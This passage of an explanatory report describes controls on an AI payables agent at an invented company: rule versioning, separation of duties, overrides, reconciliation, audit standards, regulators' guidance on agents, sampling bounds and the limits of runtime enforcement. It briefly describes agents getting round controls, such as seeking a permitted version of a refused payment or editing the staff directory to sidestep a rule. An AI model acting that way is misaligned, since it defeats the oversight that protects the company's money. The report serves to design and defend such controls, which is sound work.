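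| | Limit on the day of the request | Limit on the day of release |
|---|---|---|
| Version that applies | 3 | 4 |
| Manager's limit | €25,000 | €15,000 |
| Her approval | Counts | No longer counts |
| Result on the 16th | The gate pays | The gate asks the finance director or the chief financial officer |

Both readings are reasonable. Using the request date avoids reopening decisions people made correctly under the old rule, and the supplier gets its money on time. However, anyone who knows about the cut can rush requests through on the 14th. And if the company lowered the limit because the manager had missed false invoices, payments would still go out on her approval after the 15th.

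The company chooses the release date and adds a sentence to its policy: "The limit in force when the money leaves the bank applies, even to payments approved earlier." This fits its bound approvals, which already cover the rule version. The engineer doesn't let the agent choose the date, because one of the traps in Zhao and Lin's tests was a notice that changed a limit starting on a later date.

The drawback is that every approval under rule (b) still waiting at midnight lapses, including the finance director's approvals of larger payments. The company avoids most of these lapses by requesting approval under the rules that will apply on the due date. The payment is due on Friday and version 4 starts on Thursday, so on Wednesday the gate sends the request straight to the finance director. It still repeats the check on Friday.

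Sometimes the notice arrives late. If the engineer doesn't publish version 4 until the 20th, the gate will have accepted the manager's signature for five days too long. The company leaves the log unaltered and records, for each version, both when the rule was meant to start and when the gate began to apply it. An accountant lists the payments of €15,000 to €25,000 that went out between those two times on the manager's signature alone, and the finance director reviews them.

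### Who may change a rule

Anyone who can rewrite rule (b) can release any payment, so changes to the rules need separation of duties too. At the invented company, the finance director decides the limit in writing and the engineer writes the rule. An accountant checks the rule against the written decision and repeats the earlier tests, and then an IT administrator publishes the rule. Nobody may decide or review a change to their own authority, so changes to the finance director's limit go to the board.

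PayPal's gateway has several safeguards that suit payment rules. People cannot approve their own policy changes, and an approval can apply only to the exact edit the reviewer saw, so it doesn't cover later alterations. Administrators can schedule a change for midnight in a chosen time zone. Requests expire if nobody decides on them. The system writes each policy change and its log entry in one step, so neither can exist without the other.

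The gateway also keeps using the last working version if a new one fails to load. This is sensible for access to language models, but if the new version lowered a payment limit, the old, higher limit would stay in force. Sasidharan and colleagues have the gateway report the saved and enforced versions separately, which exposes the failure. The invented company publishes its changes a week before they take effect and checks that the gate has loaded them. If version 4 later turns out to be faulty, version 3 still expires on schedule, and the gate refuses the affected payments.

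The payables agent has no write access to the rules. The engineer may use a coding agent to draft them, but its work counts as the engineer's, so someone other than the engineer has to review it. Neither agent can edit the staff directory, because an agent that could make someone finance director could get around rule (b) without changing it.

Administrators with very broad rights can bypass all of these controls. In College Station, 14 users could alter pending approvals, although only two people outside the IT department needed that power. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2024* (2024) found that nine of 26 large agencies did not effectively restrict or monitor access to accounts with such rights. According to iTnews' *NSW agencies found wanting in privileged access review*, one agency created powerful accounts during a system change without documenting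 them, and one account stayed active for months. An Australian environment department reviewed its powerful users' activity, but some reviewers could have been checking their own work. The invented company sends the log of rule changes to an accountant who cannot publish rules.

A change that only blocks more payments needs less caution. Any member of the finance team may switch on a rule that stops the agent from releasing any payments, for instance when a forged invoice turns up, but switching it off requires the full procedure.

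### Cover for absence

If the finance director goes on leave without a substitute, payments above €25,000 stop, and she may be tempted to lend someone her password. The board therefore appoints the operations director for two weeks:

```
person:      operations director
acts as:     finance director
from:        2 November 2026, 00:00
until:       14 November 2026, 00:00
granted by:  board
```

The operations director signs under his own login. If he used the finance director's, rule (c) would check whether she had requested the payment, not whether he had, so he could approve his own requests. The chief financial officer would be a poor substitute, because nobody else could then give the second signature on payments above €100,000. Before the leave begins, the company checks that the people who remain can complete a payment of any size.

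The end date on a cover record matters as much as the name, so the company's gate ignores any record without an end date. The Government of Canada's *Follow-up audit on the testing of Delegation of Authority* concerns a department whose accounting system had accepted blank validity dates for financial signing authorities. The auditors had advised the department to complete the records or have the system treat a blank date as "not valid". The department corrected the fault and now requires an end date for nearly everyone except ministers and their deputies. It also stopped staff from entering 9999 as the year.

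Expiry limits how long someone can misuse temporary authority, but it doesn't show what they did with it. In 2015, about 80 technical staff in the Canadian department had excessive access while they fixed problems with the new system, and could have created vendors or processed unauthorised payments. The department removed the access within months and had logs of everything the staff did, but its security team never reviewed the logs. So when the finance director returns, she receives a list of every payment her substitute approved.

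### Emergency overrides

An emergency override lets people release a payment that the rules would block. The invented company already has one for outages, when two directors pay through the bank's website. The case for overrides is that no policy foresees every situation, and some payments cannot wait for a rule change. Without an official override, which leaves a record, staff may also get around the rules by sharing a password or adding a broad exception that nobody removes.

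The case against overrides is that fraudsters use them too. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers. Investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness that contributed to the fraud in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19%, and management's failure to review the work in 18%.

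Overrides were the main weakness in 19% to 20% of fraud cases at every level, from ordinary employees to owners. But the median loss was $475,000 when an owner or executive committed the fraud and $50,000 when an employee did, so an override by a director deserves a closer look. Requiring two directors to approve an override also helps less than it seems to, since two or more people acted together in 49% of the cases.

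ACFE says its cases do not represent all occupational fraud, and they include only frauds that someone discovered. "Override" also covers any way of getting past a control, and most of the overrides probably didn't involve an emergency procedure. The figures therefore can't show how often people abuse official overrides. They do suggest that missing controls are a more common problem than overrides, so a company shouldn't abandon a useful rule because it occasionally needs an exception.

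The later review is the weak point. In the Canadian department, accounts payable clerks could approve travel claims on a manager's behalf through a different part of the accounting system. The department considered this low-risk and necessary. Each year it reviewed who had this access, but it did not monitor the transactions. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) found that staff completed almost 21% of their purchasing-card reviews a month or more after the purchase. Some managers had approved apparently personal purchases as official business.

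The invented company extends its outage procedure to other emergencies and adds these rules:

- Each override releases one payment and changes no rule.
- Neither director may have requested the payment.
- The accountant who reviews it reports to the board, because one who reported only to the finance director might hesitate to question her.
- If the same reason comes up three times in a quarter, the company considers changing the rule.

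### When the policy, the accounting system and the gate disagree

The manager's limit is now recorded in at least three places: the written policy, the settings of the accounting system and the gate. Staff can update one without updating the others. In New South Wales, policy reserves purchasing cards for payments under A$10,000, but staff at 26 agencies made about 9,350 larger card payments, worth A$137 million, in 32 months. The Audit Office of New South Wales also found that some agencies' policies did not provide for regular reviews of card limits.

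Each week, a program at the invented company exports every person's limits from the accounting system and the gate and compares them with the current policy. Its results after 15 October might look like this:

| Written policy | Accounting system | Gate | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 | Nobody changed the setting | Correct it and check what the manager has approved there since the 15th |
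| €15,000 | €15,000 | €25,000 | The gate did not load version 4 | Hold payments above €15,000 that only she has approved, then load it |
| €25,000 | €15,000 | €15,000 | The policy document is out of date | Ask the finance director to confirm the decision, then correct the document |

Until someone finds out why the three limits differ, the company applies the lowest. The finance director can still approve a payment above it, so this takes a little of her time but seldom delays a supplier's payment. The program never copies one value over the others, because any of the three can be wrong.

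Sentences are harder to compare than numbers. *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (Kurz and Magg, 2025) proposes a design for banks that stores each legal clause with its effective date and compiles the clauses into checks. The invented company uses a simpler method, labelling each rule with the number of the policy sentence it came from. When the finance director changes a sentence, the engineer can find every affected rule. The engineer can also see which sentences have no rule.

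Disagreements can go unfixed even after they are found. In the New South Wales audit, repeat findings rose from 33% to 42% of all findings in a year. Of the 86 findings in the Australian National Audit Office's 2026 report, 73 were left over from earlier years. The company therefore assigns each disagreement to a named person, who has five working days to fix it. If that person misses the deadline, the lowest limit stays in force and the matter goes to the board.

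## Measuring whether the control works and what it misses

Even up-to-date rules can let money go missing. Anyone judging the invented company's finished control, such as a director or internal auditor, needs to assess its design and operation separately. The design is effective if the rules would prevent the loss when everything runs as planned, and the operation is effective if the rules ran on every payment as the company intended.

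A rule can run exactly as written and still be badly designed. Rule (b) at first let one person sign in two roles, and running it without errors would not have exposed that gap. A well-designed rule can also fail in operation, for example if the gate keeps using an old version after the company has lowered a limit.

### What US law and AS 2201 require

The Securities Exchange Act requires companies with registered securities to maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". An authority matrix probably counts as general authorisation, and an approval bound to one invoice as specific authorisation. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the company must also limit access to assets to authorised people and, at reasonable intervals, compare its records with the assets that exist, which for cash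 means bank reconciliation.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires management to assess these controls every year (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*). Larger public companies need an independent auditor's opinion as well. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed limiting the auditor requirement to companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares, which would exempt about 81% of reporting companies (Mondaq, *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*). All public companies would still have to assess their own controls (Weaver, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*). A&O Shearman expects final rules on the SEC's main proposals in early 2027 (*The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

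The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for these audits. Its *AS 2201*, from 2007, ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. An engineer's assurance that the gate checks everything is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor also runs payments through the rules and gets the same decisions.

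The PCAOB generally considers an automated control less risky than one that depends on a person, provided that the company controls who can change the program. If a fully automated control has not changed since its last test, the auditor may rely on that test instead of repeating it, which the PCAOB calls benchmarking. The gate's program could qualify, but its decisions also depend on data such as the list of role holders, which must be tested separately. A change in the business can also invalidate an old test. The PCAOB's example is a control built for positive amounts, which stops working once credits enter the file.

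Benchmarking doesn't suit the company's checking agent, because a language model's answers can vary even if nobody has changed it.

According to the PCAOB, a control can be effective despite occasional deviations. Auditors have to test the control itself, and cannot conclude that it works merely because they found no errors in the accounts.

### What supervisors said about agents in 2025 and 2026

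The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, published 12 practices for the use of AI in October 2026. It advises financial institutions to define the conditions under which an agent must ask for human approval, based on the risk of each use, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). Rule (b) is one such condition. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and that their behaviour can change when they receive new tools or prompts, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports.

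In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that covers payments, credit decisions, fraud detection and other banking work (OCC, 2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that an agent that can start customer transactions may be riskier than a more advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe adds that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose vendors change them. According to a law firm's analysis in PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the framework puts payment bots that act on their own in the highest of four risk levels and doesn't accept merely clicking "approve" as real human oversight.

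Accounting bodies have been less specific. The US Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025) reports that speakers at a December 2025 conference reminded auditors to maintain human oversight of AI-driven internal controls. CAQ's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) suggests that audit committees ask where automation may be weakening separation of duties. COSO has adapted its internal control framework, which the PCAOB gives as an example of a suitable framework, to generative AI.

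| Text | Addressed to | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 13(b)(2) | Companies with registered securities | Law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | Public companies and, for the larger ones, their auditors | Law |
| AS 2201 | Auditors of those companies | Binding on auditors |
| FSB practices | Banks and other financial institutions | Recommendations |
| OCC framework | The OCC's examiners | Sets no new requirements for banks |
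| COSO guidance on generative AI | Companies and their auditors | Guidance |
| Conference remarks and CAQ's questions | Auditors and audit committees | None |

Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. None of the seven texts binds the invented company, which is neither a bank nor listed in the United States, but the company can still use the PCAOB's tests.

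### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong permissions | Forbidden payments that the gate allowed, divided by all forbidden payments it checked | Dividing by all payments makes the rate look tiny |
| False refusals | Permitted payments that the gate blocked, divided by all permitted payments it checked | The rate falls when staff stop submitting difficult cases |
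| Share through the gate | Supplier payments on the bank statement that match a gate decision, divided by all supplier payments on the statement | Counting from the gate's own log always gives 100% |
| Overrides | Number and value per month, and the share that someone reviewed by the next working day | Zero may mean that staff use an unofficial route |
| Approval time | Time from request to decision, as a median and for the slowest tenth | Very short times may mean that nobody reads the requests |

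Suppose the gate checks 600 payments, of which the policy forbids ten. It allows one of the ten and wrongly blocks six of the other 590. The rate of wrong permissions is 10%, and the rate of false refusals is about 1%. Dividing the one wrong permission by the 585 payments that went out would give 0.17%, which understates how often the gate misses forbidden payments. The company counts needless requests for approval separately, since each takes a reviewer five minutes but doesn't block a payment.

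A low rate of wrong permissions means little without the rate of false refusals. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested 23 language models as judges of 132 instructions, some harmless and some malicious. Every judge had to block everything to meet a target of at most 5% missed violations. With a target of 10%, one judge missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. The company's checker forces this trade-off, but rules (a) to (e) don't, because they compare numbers and records.

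The measurements also have to come from a gate that can block payments. *What Can Be Enforced?* reports another experiment, in which 389 tasks ran both with and without a strict gate. 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and five succeeded only with it. Some of the five may be due to chance, but an agent that meets a refusal often tries something else, and a replay of old payments cannot show what it would try. The company therefore recalculates its rates after the first month of live operation, in addition to testing before launch.

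### What a clean sample proves

To find wrong permissions, someone has to examine payments that the gate allowed. Suppose an auditor picks 300 at random from a larger company's 50,000 monthly payments and finds no violation. If a share *p* of all payments breaks a rule, each random pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being clean. The auditor looks for the highest *p* at which 300 clean picks in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

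```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

If a sample of 300 cases contains no bad payments, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad payments is 1 per cent. For 50,000 payments a month, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 500 bad payments.

| Random sample | Violations found | 95% upper bound | Bad payments possible among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% | About 7,000 |
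| 300 | 0 | 1% | About 500 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | About 790 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | About 50 |

The invented company's accountant reviews 20 of the roughly 410 payments that the agent releases on its own each month. If the accountant finds no bad payments in the first month, about 55 of the 410 could still be bad. If the accountant still has found none after a year and 240 reviews, the upper bound is about 60 bad payments among 4,920. This result is useful, but it would not satisfy a director who wants to know that the number is close to zero.

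The calculation assumes that the auditor picks payments randomly and independently. The first 300 payments of the month are not a random sample and could miss a fault that begins on the 20th. If the auditor takes 300 payments from only ten payment runs, and faults tend to affect a whole run, the sample provides little more information than ten independent cases. Ten clean cases give an upper bound of 26%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If she notices only 80% of them, the bound of 500 rises to about 620.

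A random sample can easily miss rare, large payments. The invented company makes only two payments above €100,000 each month, so the accountant examines both.

### Re-evaluating every payment

Sampling saves work when a person has to read each case, but a program can repeat the gate's decision for every payment. A FORGE check took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side, so checking 50,000 payments would take 36 seconds. The PCAOB treats performing a control again as the strongest kind of evidence, and doing so for every payment leaves no sampling error.

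The company does this twice at the end of each month. The first time, the program uses the facts that the gate saved with each decision. A different result means the gate applied the rules wrongly, perhaps because it had loaded an old version. The second time, the program reads the original order, receipt and vendor records as they stood when the payment went out. A different result then means the gate received a false fact, such as the agent's claim that the pump seals had arrived, which the first check would miss because it uses the same saved facts.

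Both runs depend on what the log contains.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Consecutive decision number | A missing entry leaves a visible gap |
| Payment reference, the same in the gate, the ledger and the bank | Following one payment through all three |
| Agent, accountable person and chain of delegation | Repeating rule (c) |
| Tool call exactly as the agent made it | Seeing what the agent tried to do |
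| Each fact, its source record and the time the gate read it | Checking the facts against the original records |
| Running totals just before the decision | Repeating rule (d) |
| Rule versions, and the rules that determined the result | Using the limits in force at the time |
| Result, with "could not decide" separate from "refused by rule" | Telling faults from real refusals |
| Approvals, with their digests and the times of request and decision | Checking signatures and measuring approval time |
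| Payment order sent, and the bank's answer | Comparing the log with the statement |

The gate assigns the decision number before it writes the entry, so losses like those in Jing's log would show up as missing numbers. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (2026), Acciarri and Sullivan of the consultancy PwC also recommend a shared identifier, because otherwise each system records only its own part of a transaction. As a test, they suggest picking one agent's transaction at random and trying to reconstruct it from start to finish.

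Re-evaluation still can't detect a receipt that was false from the start. The accountant would do better to use her 20 monthly reviews to check for false receipts, for instance by asking the storekeeper to show her the goods.

### Finding payments that bypassed the gate

A payment that never reached the gate has no log entry to re-evaluate. The company can still find it during the daily bank statement check by matching each outgoing payment to a release in the log by reference, account and amount. If the log contains 600 releases for a month and the statement shows 604 outgoing payments, at least four payments have no matching release.

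| Bank statement | Gate's log | Number | What the accountant finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Matching release | 598 | Nothing to explain |
| No payment | Release | 2 | The bank rejected one and will send the other on the 1st |
| Payment | No release of its own | 6 | Three bank charges, one emergency payment by two directors, one invoice that the bank paid twice, and one transfer of €4,300 that nobody can explain |

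The €4,300 payment went through the bank's website, from a browser where a colleague was logged in. Excluding bank charges, the gate checked 598 of 601 supplier payments, or 99.5%. The emergency payment counts against this figure because the gate didn't check it, even though the directors followed the procedure.

Comparing monthly totals would be quicker but could miss the problem. If the bank had rejected a €4,300 invoice in the same month, the two differences would have cancelled out. Matching on the reference alone is also too weak, because someone may have changed the account number after the gate's decision.

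The comparison misses any account left off the list, so the accountant gets the list of accounts and cards from the bank. She downloads the statements herself, using a login that cannot make payments. The payables agent takes no part in the comparison because it would be checking its own work.

### Payments that follow every rule and are still wrong

An approved vendor sends a false invoice for 50 filters at €37 each, a total of €1,850. Only 30 arrived, but the driver's delivery note listed 50 and the storekeeper copied that number without counting. The invoice matches the order and the receipt, so rule (a) lets the agent pay, and the company loses €740 even though every log entry accurately reflects the records.

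A needless purchase can happen without anyone lying. For example, a site engineer might order a €1,500 pressure gauge without knowing that the same model is in the storeroom. The department head approves the order, the gauge arrives, and the agent pays a genuine invoice.

A series of payments can be harmful even when no single payment is. The company's buyers choose one filter vendor each time because it is slightly cheaper, and within 18 months its share of filter purchases rises from 40% to 90%. The second supplier closes the company's account, and the remaining vendor then raises its prices by 20%. On purchases of €45,000 a year, the increase costs the company an extra €9,000 a year. If those purchases are spread evenly, they stay within rule (d)'s limit per vendor, and the gate should not have refused any of the payments.

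Acciarri and Sullivan describe a similar case in which four agents worked in a technology company's sales, accounting, purchasing and personnel systems. Each stayed within its permissions, but together they closed deals, bought outside services and raised sales commissions without anyone comparing the amounts. In 87 cases, the commission was higher than what the deal earned after outside costs. Nobody noticed until an internal audit nine months later. Acciarri and Sullivan don't name the company or say whether the case is real, and PwC sells advice on such problems, so the case is best read as an illustration. A rule comparing each commission with the margin of the whole deal would have caught these payments, but only if someone had thought to write it.

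The company can write rules for some of these harms in the same way. It could ask a person to approve any order that would give one vendor more than 60% of a category over 12 months. Like the proxies for vague terms, this rule would flag some harmless orders and miss some harmful ones.

### What a gate can and cannot enforce

Other requirements are beyond any gate, however well someone writes the rules. In 2000 Schneider showed that a monitor which watches a program and can only stop it enforces nothing but safety properties, a result that *What Can Be Enforced?* extends to agents. A requirement is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite moment, after which nothing can repair it:

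```
P is a safety property if every history x that breaks P
has a beginning x[1..n] that no continuation can repair.
```

Rule (d) qualifies because one particular payment takes the total above €20,000, and if the gate blocks that payment, the history still complies with the rule.

*What Can Be Enforced?* considers a gate that must decide before an irreversible action and never interfere with a history that obeys the policy. It proves that such a gate can enforce a safety property if and only if it has enough data and memory to recognise every history that is still acceptable. These properties include limits per recipient and a ban on payments after the user has withdrawn access. The proof assumes the gate's facts are true, so its guarantee does not cover false facts such as the delivery note for 50 filters.

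"Every bill is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because it is never violated at a definite moment. However late a bill is, the company could still pay it. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this rule, but a gate cannot. It can't retrieve the money after allowing the payment, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that would have been confirmed.

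A due date makes the violation definite, but the gate still can't prevent it. "Every bill is paid by its due date" is violated if a bill is still unpaid at midnight on that date, and the gate can only decide on payments the agent proposes. *What Can Be Enforced?* describes how enforcement research separates events that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, and the passing of time is one it can only observe. A gate that refused every payment would never break rules (a) to (e), but it would leave all suppliers unpaid.

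Something else therefore has to start the payment. Each morning, a separate program at the invented company sends the senior clerk a list of invoices that are due within three days and have no payment under way. The company also counts late payments every month, because a company that made no payments could still score very well on the five measures above.

### Later controls for what remains

| Problem | Control | When the company finds out |
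|---|---|---|
| Missing filters | Someone other than the storekeeper counts a few deliveries without notice | The same day for the deliveries counted, otherwise at the yearly stock count |
| Money sent to a fraudster's account in a vendor's name | Comparison with the vendor's monthly statement, which still lists the invoice as unpaid | Within about a month |
| Needless gauge | Budget owner reads the list of purchases | Within a month |
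| Dependence on one vendor | Purchasing department reviews each vendor's share by category | Within three months |
| Unpaid bill | Daily list of invoices due | Before the due date |

The PCAOB accepts a later control to compensate for a weakness only if the control is precise enough to catch a loss of the size in question. If the budget owner looks only at totals and investigates when spending differs from a €200,000 budget by more than 5%, anything up to €10,000 can go unnoticed, including the gauge. The company therefore shows budget owners the individual purchases.

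Finding a loss late matters less if the company can still recover the money. The filter vendor is a real business that wants further orders, so it will probably refund the €740. A fraudster who receives €30,000 in a new account may empty it within hours, so the money may be gone by the time the company learns of the loss from the vendor's statement. The company therefore spends more effort preventing false bank details than preventing short deliveries.

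### When passing the gate becomes the goal

Critics of such controls object that people start working to satisfy the measure. Once the board sees "no violations" every month, a manager may approve a poor purchase because it passed the checks, or a buyer may choose a vendor whose invoices need no approval over one with better goods. An agent that receives a reason for each refusal may look for a permitted version of the same bad payment.

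The gate is meant to check amounts and signatures, not to judge whether a purchase is sensible. Without it, the same staff would do these checks by hand and would hardly have more time to notice a second gauge. At the invented company, the gate saves about 34 hours of review a month.

That answers the objection only if some of those hours go to questions that rules can't settle. The company reserves four of them for budget owners and buyers to review payments that passed every rule and ask whether the purchase was worth making. Its monthly report lists money paid for missing goods, needless purchases and late fees alongside the number of violations. The company pays no bonuses for low violation counts, because the easiest way to lower the count is to loosen a rule.
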